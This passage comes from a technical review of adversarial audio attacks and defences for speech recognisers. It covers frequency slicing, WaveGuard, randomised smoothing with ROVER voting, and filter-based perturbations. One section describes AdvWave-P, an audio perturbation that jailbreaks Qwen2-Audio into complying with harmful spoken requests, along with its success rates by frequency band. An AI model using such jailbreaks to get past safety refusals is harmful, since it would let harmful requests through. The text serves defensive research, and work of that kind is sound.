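The attack on the randomised filter was probably too weak to justify much confidence in the defence. Tao and colleagues thought that averaging exact gradients over many random filters would take too much computation, so they replaced the recursive filter with a simpler one that used only a limited number of past input samples. They acknowledge that a better model of the randomness might evade FIRM. Their concern about computation also seems overstated, because the filter needs only five multiplications per sample and computing its gradient takes a similar amount of work. Processing one sample at a time is slow on a graphics processor, but feasible for an attacker with enough time.

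### Filtering speech and rebuilding it

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) compared filtering with four other ways of transforming a recording. Its detector also compares transcripts from before and after the transformation. The filter weakened very low and very high frequencies. One of the other methods reduced the precision of the samples, and another reduced the sampling rate.

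The last two methods rebuilt the audio from a compact description of speech. One kept only a mel spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency range but not its phase, and then estimated the phase. The other, linear predictive coding, kept the parameters of a simple model of the vocal tract and used random noise as the model's sound source.

All five methods detected at least 95% of targeted attacks that were not designed to evade them. Hussain and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks against each method, trying to make Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser produce the same chosen phrase from both versions of each of 100 recordings. The table gives the average peak amplitude of the perturbations that reduced the detector to chance or worse, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 32,768.

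| Transformation | Peak of perturbation | Level relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45.3 dB |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB |
| Less precise samples | 215 | −36.7 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −32.7 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 2,167 | −16.7 dB |
| Mel spectrogram | 2,461 | −15.1 dB |

The perturbation had to be only about 1 decibel louder to defeat the filter than to defeat an undefended recogniser, but 30 decibels louder to defeat the mel method. The mel method rebuilds the audio from a compact description, which discards everything the description can't represent, whereas a filter leaves the perturbation intact at the frequencies it passes.

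Part of the gap may exist because it is difficult to optimise through an estimated phase. Even with the largest perturbations, the attack produced the exact phrase from only 31% of the recordings rebuilt from mel spectrograms, compared with 72% of the filtered ones. A better optimiser might succeed with quieter perturbations.

This is a concern for EKOS, because each sliced model relies on plain filtering. However, its filters remove far more of the spectrum than WaveGuard's, and an attacker has to get through several different ones at once. A designer could also rebuild the audio from a mel spectrogram before slicing it. Hussain and colleagues found that this step took 0.57 seconds per recording on a server processor, compared with 0.035 seconds for filtering. Their recordings were whole sentences, so a single wake word should take less time.

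### Why a simple vote fails on sentences

EKOS models choose among 12 labels, so several of them often return the same one. Recognisers that transcribe sentences return the same output less often, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words. Two recognisers that agree on nine of the ten words still vote for different sentences.

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found this problem in randomised smoothing, another defence based on voting. It adds different random noise to each of several copies of a recording, runs the same model on each copy and takes a vote. If the noise is much stronger than the attacker's perturbation, noisy copies of the clean and attacked recordings are statistically almost alike, so the vote should usually give the same result for both. But when the noise was 15 decibels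 quieter than the speech, 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts.

Counting votes word by word doesn't solve the problem, because a missing or extra word moves everything after it. Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and three recognisers return:

- turn off the kitchen lights
- turn of kitchen light
- turn off the chicken light

The fourth words are "kitchen", "light" and "chicken", so no word has a majority there. All three sentences are wrong, and each has one vote.

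The solution is to align the transcripts first. ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction), which the US standards agency NIST introduced in 1997, starts with one transcript and fits the next one to it with the cheapest combination of substituted, inserted and deleted words. It uses the time at which each word occurred to guide the alignment, then adds the remaining transcripts in the same way. In the example, it would produce these columns:

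| Recogniser | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | turn | off | the | kitchen | lights |
| B | turn | of | (blank) | kitchen | light |
| C | turn | off | the | chicken | light |
| Vote | turn | off | the | kitchen | light |

The vote recovers the correct sentence although no recogniser returned it.

Olivier and Raj compared several ways of combining transcripts, using the DeepSpeech2 recogniser and recordings of people reading aloud. DeepSpeech2's word error rate without added noise was 9.7%. The table gives the rates at two levels of added noise.

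| Method | Weaker noise | Stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| Majority vote over 100 sentences | 27% | 69% |
| Average of the model's scores over 100 copies | 25% | 62% |
| ROVER over 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| One copy, model trained on noise | 11% | 16% |
| ROVER over 16 copies, model trained on noise | 9% | 12% |

Most of the improvement came from training on noise, as the EKOS models trained on their own slices would suggest. ROVER removed another 2 to 4 points, but it becomes slow with many transcripts, and Olivier and Raj consider more than 50 impractical.

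They also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged the gradient over 16 random draws. Without the defence, the attacker could make DeepSpeech2 produce most of a chosen sentence with a perturbation 27 decibels quieter than the speech. With the stronger noise and training, the perturbation had to be much louder, only 8 decibels quieter than the speech. The defence also raised the error rate on the 100 unattacked test sentences from 8% to 14%.

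### What a sliced recogniser would have to achieve

Olivier and Raj voted over transcripts of noisy copies, but ROVER could also combine transcripts from frequency slices. They also tested a more modern recogniser, a transformer, which had a 5.7% error rate without any defence. To roughly match that, five recognisers working on separate slices would each need to get about 80% of words right, assuming their errors are independent and ROVER aligns the words perfectly. At least three of the five would then be right on 94.2% of words, an error rate of 5.8%.

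Under the same assumptions, at least three of the five would get a ten-word sentence entirely right only about 1% of the time, while the aligned vote would do so 55% of the time.

Assuming that the recognisers make errors independently overstates the vote's accuracy, since errors in the EKOS votes overlapped considerably. If all five recognisers miss the same 4% of words, the vote can match the transformer only if each one's error rate is at most about 16%. That is hard for a model that receives a third of the spectrum and has to choose among thousands of words.

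Context would help recognisers, as it helped listeners in the experiments with predictable sentences. A recogniser that can't distinguish "light" from "right" in its frequency band can use the surrounding words to choose. But context may also make the errors more alike, because when several recognisers can't clearly identify a word, they may all output the most common one. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a target phrase that sounds like ordinary English.

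The recognisers would also need accurate word timings for the alignment. This should be the easier requirement, since the rise and fall of speech is visible in every band. Training nine large recognisers, one for each slice, would take much more compute than training the small EKOS models.

Voting on each word separately has a security drawback, because no recogniser has to output an attacker's whole command. To insert a five-word command, the attacker needs three of five recognisers to output each word, but can choose whichever three are easiest to fool for that word. The attacker may also need to change only one word, since removing "don't" from "don't unlock the door" reverses the instruction.

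### Removing bands from an attack on Qwen2-Audio

Voting is even harder with audio-language models, which take speech as input and answer in free text, because two good answers may share few words. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how the success of an attack on one such model, Qwen2-Audio, depends on frequency. The attack, AdvWave-P, jailbreaks the model by adding a perturbation to a spoken harmful request so that the model complies instead of refusing. The perturbation could change each sample by up to 0.01.

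The researchers computed perturbations for 520 requests and divided the spectrum into eight bands of equal width on the mel scale. They removed one band at a time from the perturbation and added the rest to the clean speech. Another language model judged whether Qwen2-Audio had complied.

The success rate was 0.77 with the full perturbation, 0.24 without the lowest band (by calculation, about 0 to 260 Hz) and 0.05 without the highest (about 5,650 to 8,000 Hz).

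Chen and colleagues explain that they don't call this result a defence because they removed frequencies only from the perturbation and left the speech complete. A real filter that blocked one of the bands would receive the two mixed together, so it would also remove speech and might keep the model from understanding the request. The perturbations also came from an attacker who didn't expect any frequencies to be removed.

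The ranking of the bands closely followed how much of the perturbation's energy each contained, so the result doesn't show that the highest band is especially important. When Chen and colleagues divided the spectrum into eight bands with equal energy, removing any one band reduced the attack's success rate to between 0.07 and 0.16, according to a different judge. The attack seems to depend on a precise combination of frequencies, and a large gap almost anywhere in the spectrum disrupts it.

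A pilot with 20 requests is more relevant to slicing, because the researchers recomputed the attack with the perturbation confined to chosen frequencies. Two single bands gave success rates of 0 and 0.25, and the two together gave 0.40. Random sets of frequencies covering about half the spectrum averaged 0.86. An attack on this model therefore seems to need a fairly wide part of the spectrum, which is the kind of constraint slicing tries to impose. However, the random sets were scattered over the whole range, so the effects of total width and spread can't be separated. Unlike a sliced model, Qwen2-Audio also received the complete speech.

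The same study reports a limited test of the frequencies used by ALMGuard, a 2025 defence for audio-language models. ALMGuard adds the same protective sound to every recording, in mel channels where it should hinder jailbreaks without harming speech recognition too much. Chen and colleagues weakened the AdvWave-P perturbation at those frequencies, which left the attack with a success rate of 0.15. Weakening it at randomly chosen frequencies left an average rate of 0.17, with a range of 0.150 to 0.187. They call the comparison inconclusive and point out that it doesn't test ALMGuard's actual method.

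### Perturbations that multiply the spectrum

The earlier attacks in this section add sound to a recording. The ICASSP 2026 attack by Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues instead uses band-pass filters to turn parts of the existing sound up or down. If X(f) is the spectrum of the recording, adding sound changes it to X(f) + Δ(f), while filtering changes it to H(f) · X(f), where H(f) is the gain at each frequency.

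A filter can't create sound at a frequency where the recording has none, and it does nothing during complete silence. Its effect on a classifier's features is also different. If a filter multiplies the amplitude in one mel channel by a, the logarithm of that channel's energy E becomes

log(a²E) = log E + 2 log a.

Halving the amplitude therefore lowers the natural logarithm by 1.39 in every frame, whether the speech is loud or faint. Added sound changes it most in frames where the speech is faint.

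The usual perturbation budget is a poor measure of such a change. Halving the amplitude of a band amounts to adding a perturbation only 6 decibels quieter than the speech in that band. Noise added at that level would be very loud, but a listener hears the halved band only as a change of tone, which a cheap loudspeaker might also cause.

Changes outside a sliced model's bands still don't affect it, but the argument that an attacker needs more energy to fool several models no longer applies in the same way. Suppose one model gives a wrong answer when band 1 becomes 6 decibels quieter, and another when band 2 does. If the attacker can change each band by up to 6 decibels, one filter can fool both models, so separating the slices gives no protection. Shared bands might even help the defender if two models can only be fooled by opposite changes to the same band.

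Sliced models may also be unusually sensitive to filtering, since small shifts in the cut-offs made most EKOS models much less accurate. An attacker could imitate some of these shifts by turning down the edges of a band. Waking an assistant would be harder, because changing the balance of frequencies in "go" seems unlikely to turn it into the wake word. Dettmer's team attacked networks that receive the full spectrum, so the attack's effect on sliced models is untested.

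One possible remedy is to subtract each mel channel's average over the clip before classifying the clip. This cancels a constant gain wherever the speech is much louder than the noise. But in a one-second clip, the average also carries information about the word, so subtracting it could lower accuracy on clean audio. Training each sliced model with random gains in its bands might avoid that loss.
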